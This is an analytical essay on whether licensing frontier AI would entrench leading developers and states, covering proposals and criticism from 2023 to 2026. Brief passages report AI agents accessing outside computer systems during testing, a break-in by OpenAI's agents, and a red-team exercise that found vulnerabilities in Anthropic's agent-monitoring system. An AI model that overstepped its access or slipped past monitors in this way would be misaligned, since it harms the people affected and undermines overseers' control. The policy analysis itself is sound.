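# Would licensing frontier AI entrench leading companies and leading states?

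## What a licence for frontier AI is, and who has asked for one

A licence for frontier AI is government permission that a developer must have before it trains, uses internally or releases a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Governments issue comparable licences to airlines, reactor operators, drug makers and many professions. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, recommended licensing to a US Senate subcommittee, and Microsoft published a licensing plan the same month. By 2025 Altman had come to oppose requiring approval in advance, but in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked for binding rules on the most capable systems. US legislation had still largely stalled by the end of November 2026, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles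 for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

Critics have objected since 2023 that permits reward whoever is already ahead. They worry about entrenchment, which means that a rule makes a lead last longer than it otherwise would. Whether the objection applies to a given proposal depends in large part on what kind of rule it is, and the terms companies use don't reliably show that.

### How a licence differs from registration, disclosure, audit and liability

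A licensing law needs a threshold, a standard and an official who can refuse. The threshold is the level of computing power, capability, revenue or spending above which a developer or model needs a licence. The standard is what the applicant has to show. The official can refuse a licence and usually withdraw it later, which is not possible under the alternatives to licensing.

Registration requires a developer to notify the government about a model, but the government has no power to block it. Disclosure laws also give the government no such power, but they require the developer to publish its safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are disclosure laws. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company supported both.

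In an audit, an outsider checks the developer's claims against a standard. A bad report does not stop the developer unless another law attaches a consequence to it. California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, is a weak audit law. It has a state agency write criteria for designating independent evaluators but does not require developers to hire one, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) points out. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register that covers AI auditors but not developers.

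Under liability rules, a developer does not need permission in advance, but a court can order it to pay for harm it has caused. The prospect of paying is supposed to make the developer careful.

Rules that let a government block a model without requiring it to approve one are harder to classify. A licence requires the developer to wait for approval, while a veto lets it go ahead if the government does nothing. American merger control is a veto, since large companies notify the agencies, wait for a set period, and may then close the deal unless the agencies act. For an AI developer, there is almost no difference if the law also makes government testing a condition of release. Such a rule is in substance a licence, because the regulator can hold a model back by not finishing the test.

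David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made the same point in August 2026 about a proposed body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices US stockbrokers. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he said the body would report to the government and would test and approve models before release, and he called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue US driving licences. Sacks opposes the plan and wants it to sound bad, but he is right to liken the body to a licensing office if it can reject a model.

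A government can also use laws written for other purposes to stop a model. The Trump administration did this in June 2026 when it put export controls on two Anthropic models, as Masnick described on Techdirt.

### Training, internal use and release

A licence can apply at three points in a model's life, and the holder can be expected to prove different things at each.

Before training, there is no model to test, so a regulator can examine only the developer and its plans: how much computing power the run will use, how well the company protects its model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could use to run the model), how its previous model behaved, and what it expects the new one to be able to do. Most of this evidence is prediction. Acting this early is attractive because it can prevent a dangerous model from being built.

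During internal use, the model exists but only the developer's staff and systems have access to it. It can now be tested, and the central questions are whether it follows instructions, whether people can monitor what it does, and whether it may work on its own successor. Regulators of drugs and aircraft have rarely had to consider this stage, since an unsold aircraft does little harm.

Before releasing the model to customers, the developer would have to show that outsiders cannot easily use it to build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and that its safeguards withstand attempts to get round them. If the developer publishes the weights, withdrawing the licence afterwards achieves little, because other people already have copies.

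Events in 2026 made licensing the stages before release look more urgent, though most people imagine a licence for release itself. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported that models from OpenAI and other developers accessed outside computer systems during testing. A licence that applied only to release would have come too late for these incidents. Extending it to internal use would involve officials in a company's daily research, giving them much more power and imposing a larger fixed cost on small developers.

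### The requests of 2023

The record begins on 4 May 2023, when the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer, titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". In business, a moat is an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy. The engineer argued that outside developers, building on openly available models such as Meta's LLaMA, were achieving in weeks and at trivial cost results that large companies had spent millions on. The memo recommended that Google work with those developers and did not call for regulation. It was one employee's opinion, not company policy, and became part of the licensing debate because of its timing.

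Twelve days later, on 16 May, Altman appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Asked what rules he would write, he proposed creating an agency to license AI projects beyond "a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke a licence later. He also proposed safety standards, with tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, and audits by independent experts. In his written testimony, he was less specific and asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for both development and release, though licensing and registration are very different under the definitions above. People remember his spoken proposal, which is a licence by any definition.

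Altman also told the senators that new law should not slow down smaller companies, researchers or open-source projects. Within days he repeated the point on Twitter, writing that rules should apply only above a capability threshold and that regulatory capture (regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry rather than the public) was bad. The exemption was already in his testimony, so the hearing record does not support accounts that he was retreating under criticism. He left open where the threshold would lie and who would set it.

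On 22 May Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international version of the idea in a short statement, *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the world would probably eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, for the most advanced AI. Efforts above a threshold of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance and restrict deployment. They did not use the word licence for this authority, but a body that can restrict deployment has the power to refuse it, so the proposal is at least partly a licence in substance. They wrote that companies and open-source projects below the threshold should be free of burdens such as licences and audits.

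Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, followed on 25 May with *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. The company's president, Brad Smith, proposed that a new agency license both highly capable models and the data centres that run them. The data centre licence, which was not part of Altman's plan, would have regulated the cloud business, in which Microsoft was one of the few large suppliers. A developer without its own data centre would have had to rent from a licensed one.

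Anthropic asked for what was in substance a release licence in July 2023, a little over two months after Altman's request. Amodei told the same Senate subcommittee that new and more powerful models should have to pass safety tests before release, some of them run by third parties and government experts, and compared the models with cars and aeroplanes. In June 2026, however, he wrote that Anthropic had concluded, in the conditions of 2023 and 2024, that transparency was the right approach, since nobody yet knew what form the risks would take and premature law might miss them.

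### The retreat, and the return in 2026

Over the next two years, Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for less regulation. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models. Anthropic asked for amendments so that the state would act mainly after harm had occurred, and OpenAI opposed the bill. Neither position fits well with wanting licences, although a company can consistently prefer a federal regulator to a state one.

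Two years after proposing prior approval for the most capable models, Altman warned against prior approval in general. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025, a senator asked him about a European-style process of prior government approval, and he answered that it would be "disastrous". He asked for a single light-touch federal framework instead. He may still have wanted a narrow licence and objected only to a broad one, but he did not say so at the hearing.

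In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks had become definite enough for binding rules. Using the Federal Aviation Administration as his model, he proposed that frontier models undergo technical testing and auditing, and that the government block or reverse the release of any that fail to meet high safety standards. This amounts to a revocable licence for release, though he did not call it one.

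On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that AI which speeds up AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists the company's requests: common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting, monitoring for misaligned behaviour, prompt written notice when a model gets round its security controls, and mandatory evaluation "gates" before deployment. Most of these are disclosure or audit requirements. The gates could be a licence if the government decides whether a model has passed, but not if the developer or its auditor does. OpenAI named no federal bill, and Diario TI observed that Congress and the regulators would still have to settle the thresholds and the authority of the assessors.

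OpenAI's position on scope had changed very little since 2023. It wanted the rules to cover only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, and did not want them used against open models, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. A week later, Lehane told reporters in Washington that OpenAI favoured two bipartisan efforts in Congress but would support "whatever we can get through", NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports.

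On 1 November, OpenAI's Lehane promised proposals for "speed limits" on the most powerful systems in an interview with VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and judging the first one mainly by whether people can still monitor the model. Like a licence, the scheme has thresholds and a burden of proof, but it is not a licence because OpenAI proposed it as a shared industry standard, with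 no official who could refuse permission.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei asked for different things in his two essays of autumn 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he proposed three steps: evaluators inside the companies, joint work by industry and democratic governments on the pace of AI, and coordination with China while keeping export controls. None of these is a licence, although the second could lead to one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turned to legislation and named five principles. A hostile Hot Air column, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), gives further detail on several of them.

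1. Risk assessment. A company would assess the risks of each new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Sensitive material would go to evaluators or regulators without necessarily becoming public. This is disclosure.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or third parties that they license, would test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block commercial release and also internal training and deployment if the risk to the public was unacceptable. This is a licence in substance at all three points.
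3. Embedded evaluators. People from the government or from private bodies that it licenses would work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei's comparison is bank supervision. This is a continuous form of audit.
4. A speed limit. A significantly more capable model could not help to improve later frontier models until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. A fixed delay that binds everybody equally is not a licence, though an agency that can extend it at will comes closer to holding one.
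5. Pacing the frontier. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security measures that go with them, and would block the training or deployment of models that passed a threshold without the measures. Amodei suggests CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department. This too is a licence in substance.

The fifth principle goes further than the second, which requires officials to find an unacceptable risk before blocking a model. It lets them stop a model that is too capable for the safeguards around it, even if nobody has identified an imminent danger. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He also wants a well-defined administrative process to keep blocking decisions under the second principle from being arbitrary or secret. He would keep the alternatives to a licence in force alongside it. In passages that the commentator Zvi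 Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi, Amodei says that complying with the new law should not shield a company from liability and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

The strongest licensing proposal on record came from a company that does not call it licensing, eleven days after its stock market debut. The timing helps explain why the suspicion of 2023 came back so quickly, though it proves nothing about the company's motive.

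### Two objections

The objection concerning companies is that a licence is an entry barrier, a cost or rule that falls more heavily on a newcomer than on an incumbent, which is a company already in the market when the rule takes effect. On this view, today's leading developers can pay for tests, lawyers and secure buildings that their challengers cannot afford. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that the AI companies were "asking for barriers to entry", as NDTV Profit reported. He was answering a question about exemptions from antitrust law, so his remark covers more than licences.

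The objection about states is that, under an international rule, the countries that already have frontier developers would write the standard and supply most of the inspectors. A latecomer state, meaning one with no frontier developer when the rule takes effect, would need its rivals' permission to catch up. The objection applies most obviously to OpenAI's proposal of May 2023.

Either objection can hold while the other fails. If the United States alone adopted a licence that delayed every American model by some months, start-ups in California might never recover from the cost. That would leave the leading companies safer at home, while Chinese developers could use the delay to close the gap. A delay of months would matter because the leads are small. Amodei says in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that American companies are rarely more than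 a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Stanton reports that Amodei proposes combining domestic regulation with export controls on chips. If the American lead then survived, the export controls might be the reason, and the licence might have had nothing to do with it.

Licensing could also entrench leading states without entrenching leading companies. For example, an international body could limit frontier development to a few countries and let any company inside them compete on equal terms. Licensing might also cause neither kind of entrenchment, if the cost of computing power alone would have kept the same companies and states ahead.

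## The case that licences would protect the leading companies

Companies usually lobby against regulation, so critics are suspicious when leading AI developers ask for it. Economists have argued since 1971 that companies may seek regulation because it protects them from competitors. Critics of AI licences apply this idea in several ways, some much more convincing than others. Getting a licence takes money and time, the requirement worries investors, and the licensing standard may copy what the leading companies already do. A developer that publishes its model's weights may be unable to get a licence. The agency in charge may also have to learn about AI from the companies it regulates.

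### Why an industry might ask for regulation

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. The common view had been that governments regulate to protect the public, though often clumsily. Stigler listed four things an industry can want from the state: subsidies, control over new entrants, control over substitutes for its product, and fixed prices. An AI licence would provide control over new entrants, and also over substitutes if it kept out freely available models.

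Politicians go along with this, in Stigler's account, because the gains go to a few companies while the losses are spread over many people. Each incumbent gains enough from keeping newcomers out to justify paying lobbyists, but each customer loses so little that finding out about the rule is hardly worth the effort. Companies that never get started can't lobby at all.

The theory fits an industry with a handful of leaders, but it does not show that any particular rule those leaders support is bad. It also has to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic asked for less regulation in 2024 and 2025. A follower of Stigler could answer that companies ask for whatever suits them at the time. That may well be true, but this answer makes the theory hard to refute.

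A licence would cost the leading companies money, but they might still want one. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Steven Salop and David Scheffman, 1983) explains that an incumbent can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. The rivals then sell less or leave the market, and the price rises. Roughly, the incumbent gains if the price rises by more than its own cost per unit does. It does not have to lose money first, unlike a company that sells below cost to ruin a competitor.

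In the same year Bruce Yandle, an economist then at the Federal Trade Commission, described the politics in an article called *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on religious grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the bans because they profited when the legal shops closed. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* (2026) applies the phrase to AI, with people who fear the technology as the Baptists and the leading companies as the bootleggers. The roles are harder to separate in AI, because the same executives may both believe the warnings and stand to gain from licensing.

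### The cost and the wait

A cost that is the same for every applicant is a greater burden on small applicants than on large ones. In a hypothetical example, two developers each need a licence to release a model. The licence costs $50 million per model in testing, legal work and security, and takes six months to obtain.

| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training the new model | $200 million | $2 billion |
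| Running costs per month | $10 million | $100 million |
| Sales per month before release | none | $400 million |
| Sales per month after release | $25 million | $600 million |
| Approval cost as a share of training cost | 25% | 2.5% |

Assume a model sells for 18 months before something better replaces it. Without a licence, the small developer takes in $450 million. It spends $200 million on training and $180 million on running costs, which leaves a profit of $70 million. The approval cost reduces the profit to $20 million. The review then costs another $60 million, because the developer has to pay its staff and rent computers for six months with nothing to sell. It ends up losing $40 million, though it would still have made a profit if it had faced only the approval cost or only the wait.

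The large developer keeps selling its older model during the review. It makes $300 million a month after running costs, enough to cover the approval cost in about five days. The delay deprives it of the extra $200 million a month that the new model would have brought in, or $1.2 billion over the six months. This is a much larger dollar loss than the small developer's, but the large developer can bear it.

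Whether the large developer profits from the licence depends on how many small developers drop out. Each small developer's sales are worth $450 million, so three would have to drop out, and all their customers would have to move to the large developer, for it to recover its $1.25 billion loss, even ignoring the cost of serving those customers. With fewer dropouts, the licence leaves the large developer poorer but safer from competition, so a licence can entrench a leader that would prefer not to have it.

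The result depends on whether every developer waits. If foreign developers do not, the new model may be six months out of date when it is released and sell for only 12 months, and the small developer would then lose $130 million. A licensing threshold set above the small developer's size would exempt it, so the example is not an argument against a licence that only the largest developers need.

The costs may also recur, because developers update their models often. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that a regulator would have to decide when an update is substantial enough that the developer must apply again. They describe how the US Food and Drug Administration has tried to deal with this for medical devices by letting one approval cover a set of changes planned in advance, but they doubt that the same approach and timetable would suit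 frontier models.

### Investors and standards

Investors also have to consider the chance that the agency will refuse a licence. Suppose the small developer in the earlier example faces no approval cost or wait, but has a one-in-four chance of refusal once the model exists. Its investors have a three-in-four chance of making $70 million and a one-in-four chance of losing the $200 million they spent on training. On average they gain $2.5 million, a poor return for the risk. A large developer that is refused can still sell its older model and try again.

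If a developer needs the licence before training, a refusal comes before it has spent the $200 million. But officials can then judge the applicant only by its plans and record, and a newcomer has no record. Investors would probably worry less about a strict standard than a vague one if the developer could run the tests itself beforehand.

The standard may favour the leaders even when it is clear. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei wants the government to make everyone do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. If it did, Anthropic would have to change little, while a company with different methods would have to rebuild them. Guha and colleagues observe that Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, which made release depend on tests and suggested outside verification for more dangerous models, could easily become a licensing regime.

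A regulator has good reason to start from existing practice, because it shows what developers can do. The danger is prescribing the method instead of the result. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, gives an example of regulating the result in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). The talking toy Tickle Me Elmo gave off a weak radio signal, so it had to meet the commission's criteria for interference, but the commission did not tell the manufacturer how to design the toy.

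AI regulators would find this hard to imitate. Officials can measure a radio signal, but according to Guha and colleagues, defining a test for a general-purpose model is exceptionally difficult without knowing what people will use it for. If officials can't measure the result, they are more likely to fall back on a list of approved methods, most of which the leading companies wrote.

### Models with published weights

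The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. A licence could exclude such models however large or wealthy their developers are. Jeremy Howard made this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards for the most capable models, with licences as one way to enforce them.

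Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that any of them won't be misused. A company that keeps its weights private can avoid this problem by selling a restricted service and refusing some requests. A developer that publishes its weights has no such control, since anyone can retrain the model for a new purpose. If two developers trained identical models, the one that kept its weights private might get a licence while the one that published them could not.

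Howard's larger worry is the power that people inside the licensed companies would gain by having the full model while everybody else had the restricted service. He expects that if AI became very powerful, outsiders would steal the weights or try to take over the companies that held them, and the companies would know far more than the governments supervising them.

This mechanism seems the hardest to fix by adjusting a licence. A government can waive a fee or shorten a review, but it cannot give a developer control over copies of its model on other people's computers. The excluded models may also be the leaders' most serious long-term competition, as The American Conservative suggests. It reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used the open-weight model GLM to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Claude's restrictions on cybersecurity requests had prevented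 Hugging Face from using Anthropic's models.

Excluding open-weight models may still be justified, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are out. Howard replies that the law should regulate the use of models rather than their development, because a model can cause harm only when someone uses it. The Hugging Face attack counts against the claim that development does no harm, since it happened during the developer's own testing. Not all the companies ask for the exclusion, and OpenAI's proposals of September 2026 would spare open models.

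### An agency that depends on the industry

Wheeler used to chair the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves, so his criticism of it deserves some weight. He recalls in the Brookings article that the government originally expected broadcasters to provide diverse voices, competition and fairness in return for their licences, and that the industry gradually got those duties weakened or removed. The licences had made broadcasters rich, and they used their wealth to gain political influence.

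The comparison fits AI only in part. Two radio stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place, so the commission had to turn some applicants away. Nothing similar limits the number of AI developers that could meet a safety standard, and Wheeler notes that AI algorithms are not scarce. His experience is stronger evidence that licensees' duties erode than that AI licences would have to exclude competitors.

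An AI agency might also drift because it lacks technical experts. Guha and colleagues have significant concerns about whether the government can hire, train and keep enough of them. Officials without their own experts have to rely on the companies to judge what is dangerous and what is feasible, and they may come to see the industry as its leaders do, even if nobody bribes them. Howard also fears the opposite problem, where a licensing board that decides who may build the most powerful technology becomes the most powerful group in the world.

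Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts about capture in the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked which outcomes would amount to capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers take up, in 15 of the interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. The media and the prestige of industry figures came up in 7 each.

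The experts mainly feared that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. The first two are the opposite of a strict licence, so on this view a company that defeats a licensing bill may have captured policy just as much as one that writes it. Seventeen interviews can show how informed people think the companies exert influence, but not how much that influence changed any law.

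### What the critics want instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that governments could not enforce licences and that licences would concentrate the industry (*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, AI as Normal Technology). These objections seem to conflict, because if anybody can train a model without a licence, it is not obvious how licences could protect the companies that have them.

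Both objections can hold if different competitors respond differently. A law-abiding start-up would apply for a licence and bear the cost, while criminals, foreign developers and people running downloaded models would not. Licensing would then protect the incumbents only from legal competitors at home. Wheeler makes a similar point using the example of pirate radio. When he was at the commission, it shut down a station in a Brooklyn attic that consisted of an ordinary laptop and a transmitter, and he expects "pirate AI" to be just as easy to set up.

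How well a licence could be enforced depends on how much it costs to train a model. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Falcon, one of the best open models of 2023, would cost less than $1 million to train, using 384 chips for 60 days. They also noted that training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. For any fixed level of capability, they thought a licence would delay unlicensed developers by a few years at most. But frontier models may not get cheaper to train just because existing capabilities do, and a licence that moved with the frontier would always cover the expensive models.

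They also think concentration is dangerous in itself. If thousands of applications depend on one model, a flaw in that model affects all of them. If many employers use it to screen applicants, the same person may be rejected by all of them. They would prefer many different companies, academics and non-profit groups to build and test advanced models.

By May 2026 they had reduced their estimate of how much time restrictions could gain. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they put the gap between the best models and the publicly available ones at a few months at most. They recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks, whoever carries them out. Their proposals include screening orders for synthetic DNA, paying experts to find software flaws, and using AI to test the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids. They concede that the US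 government has a poor record at this kind of work, and that testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time. Resilience would not create an entry barrier, but it does little about the risk of a developer losing control of its own model.

Howard wants open development, liability for people who misuse AI, and a duty to disclose when someone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure. Guha and colleagues want developers to report harmful incidents, and want the government to oversee private auditors without creating a new super-agency. Wheeler does want a new agency, which would enforce standards for everyone who offers AI, not just a few licensed companies. A small developer would have more rules to follow under his plan than under a licence limited to frontier developers, so not every alternative to a licence is easier for newcomers.

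### The charge that "pacing" is a cartel

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" over its support for California's disclosure law. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The argument became more heated in September 2026, after Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier and Altman agreed with him.

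In a post on 13 September, quoted in Townhall (2026), Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that they had a duopoly at the frontier, so they could slow it without anybody's permission. He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", an approval process that overrides product liability, and evaluators to police competitors who are not even at the frontier.

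A cartel is an agreement among competitors to limit what they sell or keep prices up. The American Conservative explains why AI companies might want one. Each spends enormous sums on training because the others do, and a joint slowdown would let them all spend less without being overtaken. Cartel members are tempted to cheat, so they need a way to watch one another. The magazine compares Amodei's proposal for verifying safety commitments to the published rates that exposed price-cutting among American railways. It also notes that he has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies can discuss safety.

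The need to save money seems a more plausible motive for some companies than for others. The American Conservative says that the AI companies are not exactly profitable and that OpenAI's losses were still growing in the second quarter of 2026. Karpf, who opposes the proposal, says that Anthropic had just made a profit for two quarters in a row and was winning the race. A leader with growing sales has less need of a truce, although it might still want one to preserve its position.

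The two companies might also need the waiver to follow Sacks's advice. Either could slow down by itself, but he wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for them "to agree not to build it", and an agreement between competitors to hold back a product can draw antitrust scrutiny. If only those two slowed down, the companies a few months behind would catch up. This is an argument for a rule that covers every frontier developer, and it holds whether or not the leaders want to make more money.

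The cartel charge does not fit Amodei's November proposal on liability, because the proposal would leave companies open to lawsuits. A narrow waiver for safety discussions would also leave companies free to compete on price, if officials could keep the discussions to safety. The charge is strongest where nobody outside the companies can check what they discuss.

### Whether METR is independent

Sacks also told the companies to stop pretending that METR was independent. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of advanced AI systems. Amodei named it as an example of an evaluator that companies should allow inside. The dispute matters for licensing because evaluators who favoured Anthropic could approve its models and delay its rivals'.

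The American Conservative says that METR's funders include the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, added that Anthropic shares belonging to the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help to fund foundations that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported this claim without checking it, and cited Forbes estimates that Moskovitz and his wife moved a stake of up to 0.8% of Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the couple's foundation and brought them no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation.

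METR's funding page, as of late November 2026, only partly settles this. It says METR has never accepted money from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. The donors it names include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts. It does not name Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving or Moskovitz's foundation, but the list ends with "many others", so their absence does not refute the claim. The page also mentions pooled funds without saying who paid into them.

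METR says in *Why donate?* that it does not take donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its founder, Beth Barnes, posting as elizabethbarnes, wrote earlier in *Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. The current rule doesn't mention investors, or foundations that own shares in an AI company. No one has shown that Anthropic pays METR. It is fair to ask whether some of METR's donors would be richer if Anthropic did well. The published list isn't enough to tell, but METR could settle the question by naming all its large donors and their holdings.

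Personal ties are easier to document, because METR discloses them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that several people at METR used to work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. Karpf expects pay to make the problem worse. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he thinks evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the people at the next desk will eventually apply to join them.

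METR's published work gives some reason to doubt that METR goes easy on Anthropic. According to its list of publications, a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, with similar results. The same month, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

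Gyges's more serious objection is that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. In a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that it had not meant to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability" and that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. Karpf points out that bank supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it. A law could give AI evaluators the same standing, as Amodei's November proposal would.

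A licensing regime would still have to settle who pays the evaluators. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator paid that much by the company it evaluates has a more direct conflict of interest than any that critics have shown at METR.

### What a self-interested motive shows

Many of the critics do not think Amodei is lying. Karpf believes that he is sincere and also that everything he proposes happens to benefit Anthropic. Albergotti (2025), who had covered technology companies for years, wrote in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

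A proposal for licences might be right even if the people making it were acting out of self-interest. Whether a licence would prevent a disaster depends on what AI systems can do and how well officials can test them, not on the proposer's motives. Sunday closing laws may have reduced drunkenness even though bootleggers wanted them. If self-interest were enough to refute an argument, it would also refute Sacks's, since he is a venture capitalist and venture capitalists fund the start-ups that a licence might burden.

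A company's motive affects how much its word counts as evidence. If Anthropic would ask for a licence whether or not the danger was real, the public learns nothing about the danger from the request, and officials need evidence from people who do not stand to gain. What a company says or does counts for more when it goes against the company's interest, as when Anthropic delayed training its latest model or Amodei declined to ask for protection from lawsuits.

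Knowing supporters' motives also helps readers see which parts of a proposal to check most carefully. The Baptists wanted people to stop drinking on Sundays, but the bootleggers only needed the legal shops to close, so a ban that the police never enforced against illegal sellers suited them. An AI licence that was strict with applicants but did little about unlicensed or stolen models would have the same fault.

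## The case that licences can bind the leaders and spare everyone else

Supporters of licensing mostly accept that permits cost money and take time, but argue that lawmakers can keep that burden off small developers. Some add that only a few companies could compete at the frontier anyway, so licensing would do little to reduce competition. Others would accept less competition in return for a lower chance of disaster.

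### Licensing only the largest efforts

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the white paper that Jeremy Howard criticised, proposes rules only for "resource-intensive" AI efforts. It leaves out narrow models, even dangerous ones such as a model that designs toxic compounds, because more targeted laws can deal with those. It suggests that a regulator could begin with models trained on more than some very large amount of computing power. Besides licences, it considers voluntary certification and a supervisor with power to punish violations.

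Such a threshold is a guess about which models are dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues want to cover models that could turn out to be dangerous, before anyone knows whether they are, so some developers would pay to test harmless models. They also say the scope should eventually depend on more than computing power, because good data and better algorithms can produce equally capable models. A small developer with an unusually efficient method might then need a licence too. Some of the paper's 24 authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which does not reassure critics who think the leading companies want these rules for their own benefit.

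*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a procedure based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A developer planning a training run above a high computing threshold would need permission to start. It would have to describe the model, predict its capabilities and agree on safety and security measures. During training, the regulator would list the conditions for release, and the developer would design an experiment to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results before allowing release.

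Each applicant would propose its own experiments, which partly answers the worry that officials would copy the leading companies' methods into the standard. But a newcomer would still have to persuade officials that an unfamiliar experiment was good enough, while the leaders could reuse experiments that officials had already accepted.

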